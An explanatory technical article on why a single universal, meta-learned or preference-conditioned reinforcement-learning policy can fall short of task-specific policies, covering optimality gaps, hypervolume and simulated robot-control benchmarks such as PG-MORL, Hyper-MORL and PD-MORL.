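# Why a single meta-learned policy can fall short of task-specific policies across many tasks or preferences

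## What a universal policy is and what its losses are measured against

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns a policy by acting and receiving rewards. A policy is a rule that takes the current situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Engineers usually train a task-specific policy, which serves one purpose. For example, if a robot's controller was trained to make it run fast, an owner who would rather save the battery needs another controller. A universal policy is a single trained policy meant to serve a range of purposes.

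Keeping a separate policy for each task or preference soon becomes unwieldy. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) write that the main drawback of learning one policy per trade-off between goals is that the number of policies can grow significantly with the size of the problem. A universal policy avoids this growth, but it may earn less on a given task or preference than a policy trained specifically for it. Researchers define universal policies differently and compare them with different baselines, so this shortfall must be measured with care.

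### Tasks, returns and preferences

A task is one decision problem, with its own rewards and its own rules for how actions change the situation. The return of a policy π on a task τ is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards usually counting a little less:

$$J_\tau(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_\tau(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step t, $r_\tau$ is the task's reward, T is the last step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A task distribution, p(τ), gives the probability of meeting each task. The tasks could in principle have nothing in common, but *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) notes that they commonly share the same situations and actions and differ in rewards, dynamics or starting points. For example, a robot that walks on gravel and later on ice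 faces two tasks because the dynamics differ, even if the reward is the same.

Owners can also want different things. Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, give the example of a four-legged robot with two conflicting goals, speed and energy efficiency. Each policy for such a robot has two returns, one per goal, and no single policy is best on both. A preference vector settles the matter for a particular user. It is a list of non-negative weights, summing to one, that say how much each goal counts. Linear scalarisation then turns the two returns into one number by taking their weighted sum:

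$$J_w(\pi)=w_1\,J_{\text{speed}}(\pi)+w_2\,J_{\text{energy}}(\pi)$$

Fixing the weights w makes the problem an ordinary task with a single return, so a population of users with different weights is a task distribution. In *Meta-Learning for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2018) trained on such a distribution by drawing preference vectors at random and treating each as a task.

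Suppose the robot can learn three gaits, and three users weight speed and energy as shown in the column headings. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Gait | Speed return | Energy return | User (0.9, 0.1) | User (0.5, 0.5) | User (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Trot | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Amble | 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 6 | 9.2 |

The user who cares mostly about speed should get the sprint, the user who cares mostly about saving energy should get the amble, and the user in between should get the trot.

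### Three kinds of universal policy

The plainest kind is one fixed policy, chosen to have the highest average return over the task distribution:

$$\pi_{\text{fixed}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\big[J_\tau(\pi)\big]$$

A universal policy receives no information about the task it faces. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes such a policy as optimal "in expectation" and contrasts it with one that is optimal "in instance", meaning optimal for the particular task.

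If the robot's owner is equally likely to be the speed enthusiast or the energy saver, the sprint and the amble both average 6 and the trot averages 7. The trot wins, although it is neither user's favourite. There is a general reason for this. Because the scalarised return is linear in the weights, the average over users is the return under the average weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[J_w(\pi)\big]=\bar w_1\,J_{\text{speed}}(\pi)+\bar w_2\,J_{\text{energy}}(\pi)$$

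The best fixed policy is thus the task-specific policy for a user with the average weights, here (0.5, 0.5), even if no such user exists.

Averaging the data is riskier than averaging the weights. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case with two tasks and three actions in which a program learns only from old records. Near-optimal policies produced the records, so each of the two outer actions appears only where it paid off. Pooling the records without task labels gives both outer actions an apparent reward of 1 and the middle action 0. A policy fitted to the pooled records picks the outer actions and averages 0 over the two tasks, while the middle action would average 0.5.

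A fixed policy may also have a memory. Beck and colleagues describe networks that carry a record of past rewards from one episode to the next, so they can adapt their behaviour as evidence about the task accumulates, without changing their trained parameters.

A meta-policy is a starting point for further training. Write θ for its parameters and $U_\tau(\theta)$ for the parameters that result from a few updates on task τ. The objective is

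$$\theta_{\text{meta}}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\big[J_\tau\big(\pi_{U_\tau(\theta)}\big)\big]$$

The best-known recipe is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Beck and colleagues set out as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the current policy runs on a sampled task, and one gradient step on the resulting data gives adapted parameters:

$$\theta'_\tau=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_\tau(\pi_\theta)$$

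The adapted policy then runs on the same task. The outer loop uses this second batch of data to shift the shared starting point in the direction that would have made the adapted policies better:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_\tau J_\tau\big(\pi_{\theta'_\tau}\big)$$

The step sizes are α and β. The objective does not include the starting policy's return before adaptation, so a good meta-policy may perform badly on every task until it is adapted. A meta-policy receives no description of the task in advance, only a small amount of experience on it, including rewards. In Chen and colleagues' version, the user's preference vector determines how those rewards count, so the preference affects the policy only through the updates.

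The remaining kind takes a description of the task as an extra input. When that description is a preference vector, the result is a preference-conditioned policy:

$$\theta_{\text{cond}}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\big[J_w\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s,w)\big)\big]$$

Yang and colleagues trained a network of this sort. It takes the situation and the preference weights as input and estimates each action's future return on every goal separately. They trained it on many randomly drawn preferences. A user can then enter a preference vector, and the network acts on it without further training. The same construction works for other kinds of task. For example, a designer can add the floor's friction to a robot's sensor inputs.

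These differences in information put different ceilings on the three kinds. For any task distribution,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J_\tau(\pi)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\max_{\pi}J_\tau(\pi)\Big]$$

The left side is the best average a fixed policy can achieve, and the right side is the average of the specialists. For the two users with lopsided weights, the figures are 7 and 9.2. Training cannot close this gap for a policy that must behave identically for both users. A preference-conditioned policy can reach the right side, because one function can return the sprint for one input and the amble for another. If it falls short, the cause is its training or the network's capacity. A meta-policy can also reach the right side if its updates move it far enough.

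### The optimality gap and the generalisation gap

The optimality gap on a task is the return of the best policy for that task minus the return that the universal policy earns on it:

$$\Delta_\tau=J_\tau(\pi^{*}_\tau)-J_\tau(\pi_{\text{universal}})$$

For a meta-policy, the second term is the return after adaptation. The generalisation gap compares the universal policy with itself. It is the average return on the training tasks minus the average return on unseen ones:

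$$G=\mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}\big[J_\tau(\pi)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{unseen}}\big[J_\tau(\pi)\big]$$

A policy can have a generalisation gap of zero and still have a large optimality gap. Suppose the robot trains only for the speed enthusiast and then meets the energy saver. If its policy is the trot, it earns 7 from both users, so its generalisation gap is 0. Its optimality gap for each user is 9.2 − 7 = 2.2, or 24% of what a specialist would earn. If its policy is the sprint, its optimality gap is 0 for the speed enthusiast and 6.4 for the energy saver, and its generalisation gap is also 6.4. A small generalisation gap is evidence that a policy performs consistently, but that performance may still be mediocre. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, and it recommends the measure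 as a supplement to performance on the test tasks.

The choice of comparison policy matters as much. Xu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation*, observe that several earlier analyses compared an adapted meta-policy with the policy adapted from the best possible shared starting point. Suppose the best shared start reaches a return of 8 for each lopsided user after a few updates. A meta-policy that also reaches 8 has no gap by this lenient standard and a gap of 1.2 against the specialists. Xu and Zhu compare the meta-policy with each task's specialist and derive an upper bound on the average gap after adaptation. Ye and colleagues prove that, for certain families of tasks, every policy deployed without trial runs on the new task has an average gap to the specialists above a fixed positive amount.

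Papers use terms differently, which makes their results easy to misread. Wang and colleagues use "generalisation gap" to mean the distance from the best single policy, and by that measure the trot has no gap. In Xu and Zhu's title, "universal" refers to a general-purpose update rule, which produces task-specific policies.

In practice, nobody knows the optimal return for a complicated robot, so researchers train a specialist policy and treat its return as the optimum. Specialists sometimes train badly, which can make the measured gap too small, or even negative if the universal policy gets a higher return.

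### Pareto fronts and hypervolume

When there are several goals, researchers often score a whole set of policies before any user has stated a preference. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A gait with returns (6, 6) would be pointless for this robot because the trot, at (7, 7), is better on both goals. None of the three gaits in the table dominates another. Their returns, (10, 2), (7, 7) and (2, 10), form the Pareto front, the set of attainable returns where no goal can improve without loss on another.

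Linear scalarisation picks a point from the front for each user. In the example, it selects the sprint for users whose weight on speed is above 0.625, the amble for those below 0.375, and the trot for those in between. Some fronts contain points that no weighting selects.

Hypervolume condenses the front into one number. With two goals it is the area that the front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point, and a larger area is better. Take zero on both goals as the reference. Each gait then dominates a rectangle with one corner at zero, and the hypervolume is the area that the three rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once. Cut the shape into vertical strips along the speed axis. From 0 to 2 the tallest rectangle is the amble's, with height 10. From 2 to 7 it is the trot's, with height 7, and from 7 to 10 only the sprint's remains, with height 2:

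$$2\times10+5\times7+3\times2=61$$

Suppose a universal policy reproduces all three gaits slightly worse, so that every return is multiplied by k. Each strip becomes k times as wide and k times as tall, so the total area is multiplied by k². At k = 0.9 the hypervolume is 0.81 × 61, or about 49.4, so a 10% loss in return becomes a 19% loss in hypervolume. With m goals the factor is $k^m$. The simulated walking robots of Chen and colleagues had five goals, so the same 10% loss would leave 59% of a hypervolume measured from zero.

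Taking the square root still gives a misleading comparison, because losses are rarely uniform. Suppose the universal policy reproduces the sprint and the amble exactly but never finds the trot. The hypervolume falls from 61 to 36, which is 59% of the original. If the loss were uniform, every user's returns would be about 23% lower. Instead, users with lopsided weights lose nothing, and the worst-off user, with even weights, gets 6 instead of 7, a loss of 14%.

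The choice of reference point also changes the result. Raw hypervolume depends on the units of each goal, so Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, first rescale every goal so that the lowest value on the best available front becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. They then divide the hypervolume of the generalist, one agent trained across many environments, by that of the best front. When they don't have the true front, they assemble one from specialists trained separately in each environment. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026), on language models that write circuit designs, gives the same reason for rescaling. The ratio makes environments easier to compare, but it can penalize losses heavily. For the three gaits, the ratio is 0.74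 under the uniform 10% loss and 0 for the set without the trot, because each remaining gait scores 0 on one goal.

Teoh and colleagues report a second ratio for the same agents, based on the average scalarised return over randomly drawn weights. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, their best generalist reached 0.54 of the reference hypervolume and 0.80 of the reference return. On the video game Super Mario Bros., one agent scored 0.12 on hypervolume and 0.47 on return. The return ratio was the lower of the two on a two-legged running robot, where the best agent scored 0.29 on hypervolume and 0.20 on return, with a wide spread between runs. Their "optimality gap" is the distance of the hypervolume ratio from 1, so the 46% gap on the hopping robot is a shortfall in hypervolume, while the shortfall in return was 20%.

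Chen and colleagues describe their reference point as the highest value that any policy reached on each goal. A better front lies closer to such a point, so the volume between the two would ordinarily shrink as policies improve. Chen and colleagues instead treat larger volumes as better, which makes their absolute figures hard to interpret.

### Where an optimality gap can come from

Five causes can produce an optimality gap, and more than one can affect the same policy. A meta-policy may get too few updates to get from its starting point to the best policy for the task. A policy with no description of its task has to act before it has enough evidence to identify the task. Training on one task can move shared parameters away from values that suit another. This is negative transfer if the second task ends with a lower return than it would have had without the first. Similar preferences can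 require very different behaviour, and a preference vector does not always determine a single best policy. Finally, training may have covered a user's task or preference sparsely or not at all.

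## What robot-control tests found about one policy against many

Most of the evidence on whether one policy can replace many comes from simulated robots. Two early studies compared a meta-policy with separately trained policies and reached opposite conclusions. Later studies mostly tested preference-conditioned policies, which have performed much better.

### A meta-policy as a head start

Chen and colleagues trained their meta-policy with a variant of MAML's two loops. In the inner loop, or adaptation step, each copy of the meta-policy trains for one iteration on the same recorded data, with the rewards weighted by its own random preference vector. The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and keeps the new policy close to the old one. In the outer loop, or meta-update, the program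 adjusts the shared parameters using fresh data from all the copies. This takes less computation than full MAML because it ignores how a different starting point would have changed the adaptation step. In the fine-tuning stage that follows, the program makes a new copy of the meta-policy for each preference vector and trains each copy for many iterations. The final front is made up of these separately trained policies and does not include the meta-policy.

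Chen and colleagues compared this with the Radial Algorithm, which trains a separate policy for each preference vector, starting from random parameters. They used 30 preference vectors on each of five simulated tasks: a two-jointed arm reaching for a target, a lunar lander, and three robots that had to move forward. They reported the following hypervolumes.

| Task | Goals | Fine-tuned from a meta-policy | Trained separately | Difference |
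|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 3 | 9.95 | 13.82 | −28% |
| LunarLander | 4 | 453 | 422 | +7% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 3.94 × 10⁶ | 3.64 × 10⁶ | +8% |
| Ant | 5 | 10.4 × 10⁴ | 8.62 × 10⁴ | +21% |
| Humanoid | 5 | 9.61 × 10⁶ | 8.78 × 10⁴ | unclear |

One of the exponents in the Humanoid figures is almost certainly a misprint. As printed, the figures would make the meta-policy's front more than a hundred times larger, but the accompanying text describes an improvement of almost 10%, and 9.61 is 9.5% more than 8.78. The odd reference point also affects the percentages, so the direction of each difference is more reliable than its size.

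Chen and colleagues also compared the methods without using hypervolume, by checking which method's policy earned the higher scalarised return for each preference vector. The fine-tuned policies won more often, by a wider margin on the harder tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the specialists getting stuck. A humanoid that starts from random parameters and earns reward mainly for saving energy tends to learn to fall over, whereas a copy of the meta-policy can already walk, so it can look for an economical way of walking. This is a real benefit of shared training, but it means that the specialists were some way from optimal, so beating them does not show that the fine-tuned policies had no optimality gap.

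A meta-policy does not always save data. For the Humanoid, separate training took 4,000 iterations for each of 30 policies, or 120,000 in all. One meta-update uses as much data as five ordinary iterations per preference vector. The fine-tuned policies reached the baseline's hypervolume after 690 meta-updates and 70 iterations of fine-tuning per policy, equivalent to about 100,000 iterations in total. Exceeding it by 10% took another 1,000 iterations per policy, or 30,000 in all, which brought the total above the baseline's. Chen and colleagues report that training the baseline for longer would not have helped it. For the Ant, by the same calculation, the meta-updates alone took the equivalent of 75,000 iterations, compared with 60,000 for all of the separate training.

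### The opposite result

Xu and colleagues compared their method, prediction-guided multi-objective reinforcement learning (PG-MORL), with baselines that included a meta-policy. PG-MORL maintains a population of separate policies, starting with several randomly initialised ones, each trained for a different preference vector. For each policy, it then fits a curve that predicts how much further training under a given weight would improve each goal. It selects the pairs of policy and preference vector that should enlarge the Pareto front most, trains those, and repeats. An archive stores every non-dominated policy found during training.

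The tests covered seven problems, six with two goals and one with three. Each method ran six times on each problem, with the same number of simulation steps for every method. The table gives average hypervolumes. Its last column shows the uniform loss of return that would produce the meta-policy's shortfall, calculated with the rule from the previous section and assuming a reference point of zero.

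| Problem | PG-MORL | Trained separately | Meta-policy | Meta-policy's shortfall against PG-MORL | Equivalent uniform loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 5.77 | 5.66 | 5.18 | 10% | 5% |
| Hopper, two goals (×10⁷) | 2.02 | 1.96 | 1.25 | 38% | 21% |
| Hopper, three goals (×10¹⁰) | 3.74 | 3.50 | 2.15 | 43% | 17% |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 2.57 | 2.33 | 1.23 | 52% | 31% |
| Walker2d (×10⁶) | 4.82 | 4.15 | 2.10 | 56% | 34% |
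| Ant (×10⁶) | 6.35 | 5.98 | 2.40 | 62% | 39% |
| Humanoid (×10⁷) | 4.64 | 3.53 | none | – | – |

On the Humanoid, the adapted policies never produced a front with positive returns on both goals. Xu and colleagues concluded that a meta-policy works reasonably well for every preference but "sacrifices the optimality of the control". On HalfCheetah, the loss was small, and the adapted policies covered the front more evenly than the separately trained ones, which left wide gaps between neighbouring trade-offs. On most of the other problems, the loss was far too large for the choice of metric to explain.

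Later papers repeat these scores, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. *PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) reprints them with a wrong exponent for the Ant. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports meta-policy scores that match Xu and colleagues' to every printed digit on all five problems the two papers share. All three tables almost certainly report the same measurement of the meta-policy.

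### Why the two studies disagree

Separate training beat the meta-policy on every problem in Xu and colleagues' table, while Chen and colleagues found the reverse on every task except Reacher. The most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for longer. They trained each Humanoid policy for roughly 1,000 iterations from the shared starting point, which is closer to ordinary training from a good initial guess, and their curves show the hypervolume rising during that time. Xu and colleagues adapted the meta-policy "in a few iterations", for more preference vectors than the other methods had solutions. There are theoretical reasons to expect a shortfall after so few updates.

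The implementations also differed. Xu and colleagues built their meta-policy on a public MAML codebase, whereas PG-MORL and the other baselines shared one framework and one kind of archive. With an archive, every useful policy that separate training produces on the way to its target counts toward its result. Chen and colleagues scored the Radial Algorithm only on its 30 final policies, so its front had fewer points.

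The two studies also used different goals. In Chen and colleagues' walking tasks, staying upright was one of five weighted goals, so a preference vector could give it almost no weight, and training a specialist from scratch on that vector gave it little incentive to stand. None of Xu and colleagues' problems has staying upright as a separate goal, which probably made the specialists easier to train.

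The training budget explains less of the results. Xu and colleagues held the number of simulation steps equal, but Chen and colleagues used more data for the meta-policy than for the specialists on the Ant. They also report, however, that the Humanoid specialists had stopped improving, so more data would not have helped them.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time. Rerunning Xu and colleagues' benchmark with 10, 100 and 1,000 iterations of fine-tuning would show how much of the disagreement comes from the amount of fine-tuning alone. Until someone does this, their figures are good evidence only about a briefly adapted meta-policy. Xu and colleagues also said that networks that take the preference vector as an input share the same shortcomings, but they did not test one.

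### Do the best policies form separate families?

Xu and colleagues' more fundamental objection to universal policies was that the best policies for different preferences belong to separate families, with no continuous path of good policies between them. If so, a single model whose parameters or behaviour change smoothly with the preference would have to pass through worse policies between the families.

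Xu and colleagues' evidence comes from the parameters of the policies that PG-MORL found. Each policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They used t-SNE to plot these points in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together as far as possible, and then used k-means to sort the policies into a chosen number of clusters. The policies for Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, fell into four clusters, each covering its own continuous stretch of the Pareto front.

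The researchers tested whether the policy families were real clusters by interpolating, or averaging the parameters of two policies. Within a family, the interpolated policy's returns were within 1% of the target on most problems. Interpolating between families produced errors, which the researchers took as confirmation that the families are disjoint. They also report that robots controlled by different families move with visibly different gaits. A user whose preference crosses the boundary between two families would have to switch abruptly from one network to another.

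Separately trained networks would probably form clusters even if their behaviour were identical, because reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what it computes. For example, a controller with two hidden units can compute |x| by adding their outputs. One unit outputs x when the signal x is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for −x. The controller's input weights are (1, −1). Swapping the units changes the input weights to (−1, 1), but the controller still computes |x|. Interpolating halfway between these two equivalent networks gives input weights of (0, 0), so the controller outputs zero for every signal.

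PG-MORL starts from several random networks, and every later policy descends from one of them. Policies with the same ancestor are likely to have their hidden units in the same arrangement, so interpolating between them should work. The arrangement usually differs between policies with different ancestors, whatever preferences they were trained for. Each cluster may therefore be a group of policies that share an ancestor. K-means can't settle this because it returns as many clusters as the user requests, and t-SNE can split a continuous cloud of points into separate groups.

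Two checks would separate the explanations. PG-MORL stores the full training history of its population, so a researcher could see whether each family descends from a single initial network. A researcher could also easily train several networks for one preference vector from different random starts. If those networks form clusters too, clustering is weak evidence about the effect of preferences. The different gaits are better evidence for Xu and colleagues' view, but different random starts can also produce different gaits for the same preference.

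### One continuous family

Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, tested the claim more directly, by forcing all the policies into one continuous family and measuring what it cost. Their method, Hyper-MORL, uses a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs are the parameters of another network. It turns a preference vector w into a complete policy:

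$$\theta(w)=W f(w)+b$$

Hyper-MORL produces a preference-conditioned policy. A small network, f, converts the preference vector into d numbers, usually 10. The matrix W maps these to a full set of policy parameters (11,150 for Walker2d), and b is a set of parameters shared by all preferences.

Training begins with W set to zero, so every preference produces the same policy b. For the first 15% of the simulation steps, the program trains only b, with equal weight on every goal. It then draws a few preference vectors at a time, runs the resulting policies, and adjusts W, f and b together. All the policies therefore start from the same policy, and they change continuously with the preference.

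Shu and colleagues gave Hyper-MORL the same number of simulation steps and the same policy architecture as PG-MORL. They also reran PD-MORL, the conditioned network of Basaklar and colleagues, at its published settings. The table shows average hypervolume ± standard deviation over nine runs.

| Problem | Hyper-MORL | PG-MORL | PD-MORL | Steps for Hyper-MORL and PG-MORL | Steps for PD-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
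| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 2.88 ± 0.44 | 2.60 ± 0.71 | 3.13 ± 0.14 | 12 million | 10 million |
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 5.53 ± 0.10 | 5.75 ± 0.02 | 5.89 ± 0.01 | 30 million | 10 million |
| Walker2d (×10⁶) | 5.37 ± 0.35 | 4.41 ± 0.74 | 5.08 ± 0.23 | 30 million | 10 million |
| Ant (×10⁶) | 7.49 ± 0.16 | 5.79 ± 0.25 | 7.05 ± 1.13 | 48 million | 10 million |
| Hopper, two goals (×10⁷) | 2.05 ± 0.06 | 1.96 ± 0.17 | 0.58 ± 0.81 | 48 million | 10 million |
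| Humanoid (×10⁷) | 4.32 ± 0.42 | 4.69 ± 0.29 | 1.66 ± 0.60 | 120 million | 10 million |
| Hopper, three goals (×10¹⁰) | 3.58 ± 0.25 | 3.31 ± 0.23 | 1.14 ± 1.24 | 120 million | 10 million |

Hyper-MORL had a larger hypervolume than PG-MORL on five of the seven problems. It led by 29% on the Ant and by 22% on Walker2d, the robot on which Xu and colleagues had identified four families, but trailed by 4% on HalfCheetah and 8% on the Humanoid. The smaller differences are weak evidence, because PG-MORL's own scores on the Ant and Walker2d were about 9% lower here than in Xu and colleagues' table. Those scores may be lower because Shu and colleagues scored PG-MORL's final population instead of its archive.

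Shu and colleagues also tried smaller values of d. On the Ant, Hyper-MORL still covered the trade-off between the two goals better than PG-MORL's population of separate networks when f produced only one number. In that case, every policy is b plus a multiple of a single column of numbers, so the policies lie on a straight line through a parameter space of thousands of dimensions, although Shu and colleagues describe the line as curved. The three-goal Hopper needed a d above 2 for good results.

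The clearest evidence on clusters comes from the Humanoid, where t-SNE plots by Shu and colleagues showed Hyper-MORL's policies as one continuous family and PG-MORL's as several disjoint ones. The policies had the same architecture, served the same range of preferences and reached hypervolumes within 8% of each other, so the disjoint families on that robot are at least partly a product of how PG-MORL searches. Some problems may still have best policies that no continuous family can reach. HalfCheetah may be one of them, because there Hyper-MORL produced two clearly different policies for two similar preferences and covered part of the front poorly. Shu and colleagues attribute this to flat and concave stretches of the front, which linear scalarisation cannot find.

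The common starting point seems to matter a good deal. Adding the warm-up on equal weights raised the hypervolume by more than 40% on the Swimmer and the Humanoid, and changed it by less than 10% either way on the other problems. Chen and colleagues similarly found that the Humanoid benefited from starting with a policy that could already walk.

### A single conditioned network

Like the network of Yang and colleagues, PD-MORL estimates Q(s, a, w), a list with one expected future return per goal, for taking action a in situation s under preference w. Ordinary Q-learning updates such an estimate by assuming that the next action will be the one with the highest value. With several goals, the natural choice is the action with the highest weighted sum, $w^{\top}Q$. Basaklar and colleagues multiply that sum by another factor:

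$$Q(s,a,w)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q(s',a^{*},w)\big]$$

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a'}\ S_c\big(w,Q(s',a',w)\big)\cdot w^{\top}Q(s',a',w)$$

The factor $S_c$ is the cosine similarity between the preference vector and the list of returns. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so it favours actions whose returns are roughly proportional to the preference weights.

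Basaklar and colleagues motivate the factor with an example of two actions. The goals are energy efficiency, scored from 0 to 1, and latency, scored from 1 to 10, with higher latency figures treated as better. The user's preference vector is (0.9, 0.1).

| Action | Efficiency | Latency | Weighted sum | Cosine similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| a₂ | 0.1 | 10 | 1.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

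The weighted sum selects a₂ because the latency values are numerically larger, even though the user gave efficiency nine times as much weight. Multiplying by the cosine selects a₁ instead. The user probably wanted a₁, but under linear scalarisation their stated preference implies a₂. By that measure, choosing a₁ loses 0.18, or 17% of the available return.

Rescaling the goals would have solved the problem more directly. If latency also ran from 0 to 1, the two actions would have returns of (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 1). Their weighted sums would be 0.81 and 0.19, so the plain rule would choose a₁.

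Multiplying by the cosine can also lead to a worse choice when the scales already match. The amble from the previous section has returns of 2 for speed and 10 for energy. Another gait with returns of 6 and 10 would be faster and equally energy-efficient. For a user with weights of 0.1 for speed and 0.9 for energy, the new gait's weighted sum is 9.6, against 9.2 for the amble. But its returns are less closely aligned with the weights, with a cosine of 0.91 against 0.996. Multiplying each weighted sum by its cosine gives 8.7 for the new gait and 9.2 for the amble, so the rule selects the amble even though the new gait dominates it.

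Basaklar and colleagues knew that good solutions do not always line up with the preference vector. Before the main training, they train the agent on a few fixed key preferences, one for each goal alone and one with equal weights. The resulting solutions give the direction of returns for each key preference, and an interpolator uses these directions to correct the vector inside the cosine. This reduces the mismatch if the key solutions are good. For continuous robot control, PD-MORL replaces the product with a related term, based on the angle between preference and returns, in the network's training objectives.

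PD-MORL uses two other methods to help a single network cover all preferences. A robot that is saving energy moves cautiously and falls less often, so its episodes last longer and take up more of the training data. PD-MORL therefore stores each recorded step again with other, randomly drawn preference vectors. It also divides the range of preferences among parallel workers so that every part is explored.

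In Basaklar and colleagues' own tests, PD-MORL's single network had a larger hypervolume than the published PG-MORL figures on four of five problems. It led by 25% on Swimmer, 18% on Ant, 12% on Walker2d and 2% on HalfCheetah, and trailed by 7% on Hopper. For Walker2d, PG-MORL stored 263 policies with about 2.8 million parameters in total, while PD-MORL used 340,000. The single network was still about 30 times the size of any one specialist, so a universal policy may need to be larger than any one of the policies it replaces.

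The Hopper result arose because the key solutions from single-goal training gave the interpolator inaccurate information about the front. The agent trained for speed alone scored 1,778 on speed and 4,971 on jumping height, while the agent trained for jumping height alone scored 3,533 on speed and 3,165 on height. Each agent did better than the other at the goal it was not trained for. Basaklar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest tuning the training settings.

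Shu and colleagues found the same weakness in their rerun. PD-MORL had the best hypervolume of the three methods on the Swimmer and HalfCheetah and the second best on Walker2d and the Ant, but it did badly on the Humanoid and both versions of the Hopper. Shu and colleagues suggest poor key solutions and too few simulation steps as causes. PD-MORL had 10 million steps on every problem, while the other methods had up to twelve times as many. Too few steps could well explain the Humanoid result, but this is a less convincing explanation for the two-goal Hopper. Shu and colleagues kept to the published settings, yet their score was 0.58, compared with the 1.88 that Basaklar and colleagues reported. The standard deviation of the lower score was larger than the average, which suggests that some runs worked and others failed.

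Equal numbers of steps would not have made the comparison entirely fair either, because PD-MORL reuses old data heavily and so needs more computation per step. Its 10 million steps on the Humanoid took about four days, while the other methods finished 120 million in less than one. Shu and colleagues estimate that PD-MORL would have needed about 40 days to match them.

### How the preference enters the network

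Hyper-MORL and PD-MORL are both preference-conditioned, but their results differ, which raises the question of how much the network's design matters. *MOCHA* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of two policies that each had to serve many robot designs as well as many preferences. One was an ordinary network that received the preference and the design as extra inputs, and the other was a hypernetwork with the same total number of parameters. After 3 billion simulation steps each, the hypernetwork's hypervolume was 28% larger on the Cheetah and 6% larger on the Walker. The architecture alone produced these differences, so a poor result from one conditioned network is not a reason to give up on conditioning.

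*Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* supports the same conclusion. Its method blends shared policy parameters with parameters that a hypernetwork generates for each preference. The method reached a hypervolume of 8.63 million on the Ant, compared with 7.48 million for PD-MORL, and the two methods were within 4% of each other on the other four robots.

Conditioned policies have continued to improve. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a conditioned policy for a two-goal Hopper reached a hypervolume of 1.35 × 10⁵, compared with 1.20 × 10⁵ for PG-MORL. The advantage is 12.5% in hypervolume but only 6% in scalarised return averaged over preferences, which is close to what the squaring effect would predict. Sets of separate policies have also improved. *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective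 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports larger hypervolumes than leading alternatives on seven robot-control tasks, with up to 78% fewer simulator interactions.

All of these comparisons score whole fronts, and the methods differ in their training algorithm, their use of data and much else, so a method with a better front may simply train better. To measure how much conditioning itself lowers performance, a researcher has to train the conditioned policy and the specialists with the same method and compare them at the same preferences.

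### Conditioned policies on legged robots

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) compares a preference-conditioned policy for a humanoid robot with a policy trained on fixed, equal preference weights. Both used the same network and rewards and trained for 10,000 rounds. The conditioned policy trained more stably, but the two sets of reward curves use different weightings, so comparing them does not measure the optimality gap.

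Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, trained a four-legged robot to trade off following commands, staying stable and saving energy. The requirements for a workable gait, such as the timing of foot contacts, were not part of the preference vector and had the same weight whatever the preferences. This avoids the difficulty in Chen and colleagues' tasks, where a preference vector could give staying upright almost no weight. With this design, the robot fell in 6% of difficult trials, compared with up to 21.8% for alternative designs.

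The single policy was competitive with other controllers at balanced weights and fell less often than the independently trained specialists. It also worked on a real robot without further training. Changing only the preference vector cut energy use by up to 30.4% and position error by up to 38.7% compared with the balanced setting.

A result from Mousa and colleagues points to a remaining gap. They tested 100 preference vectors in simulation, and 67 of the resulting behaviours were non-dominated. For each of the other 33, the same policy did at least as well on every goal, and better on at least one, when given a different preference vector. A user with one of those 33 preferences could usually have got a better result by entering a different preference. Some of these cases may be near-ties, since a tiny measurement error can make one behaviour dominate another.

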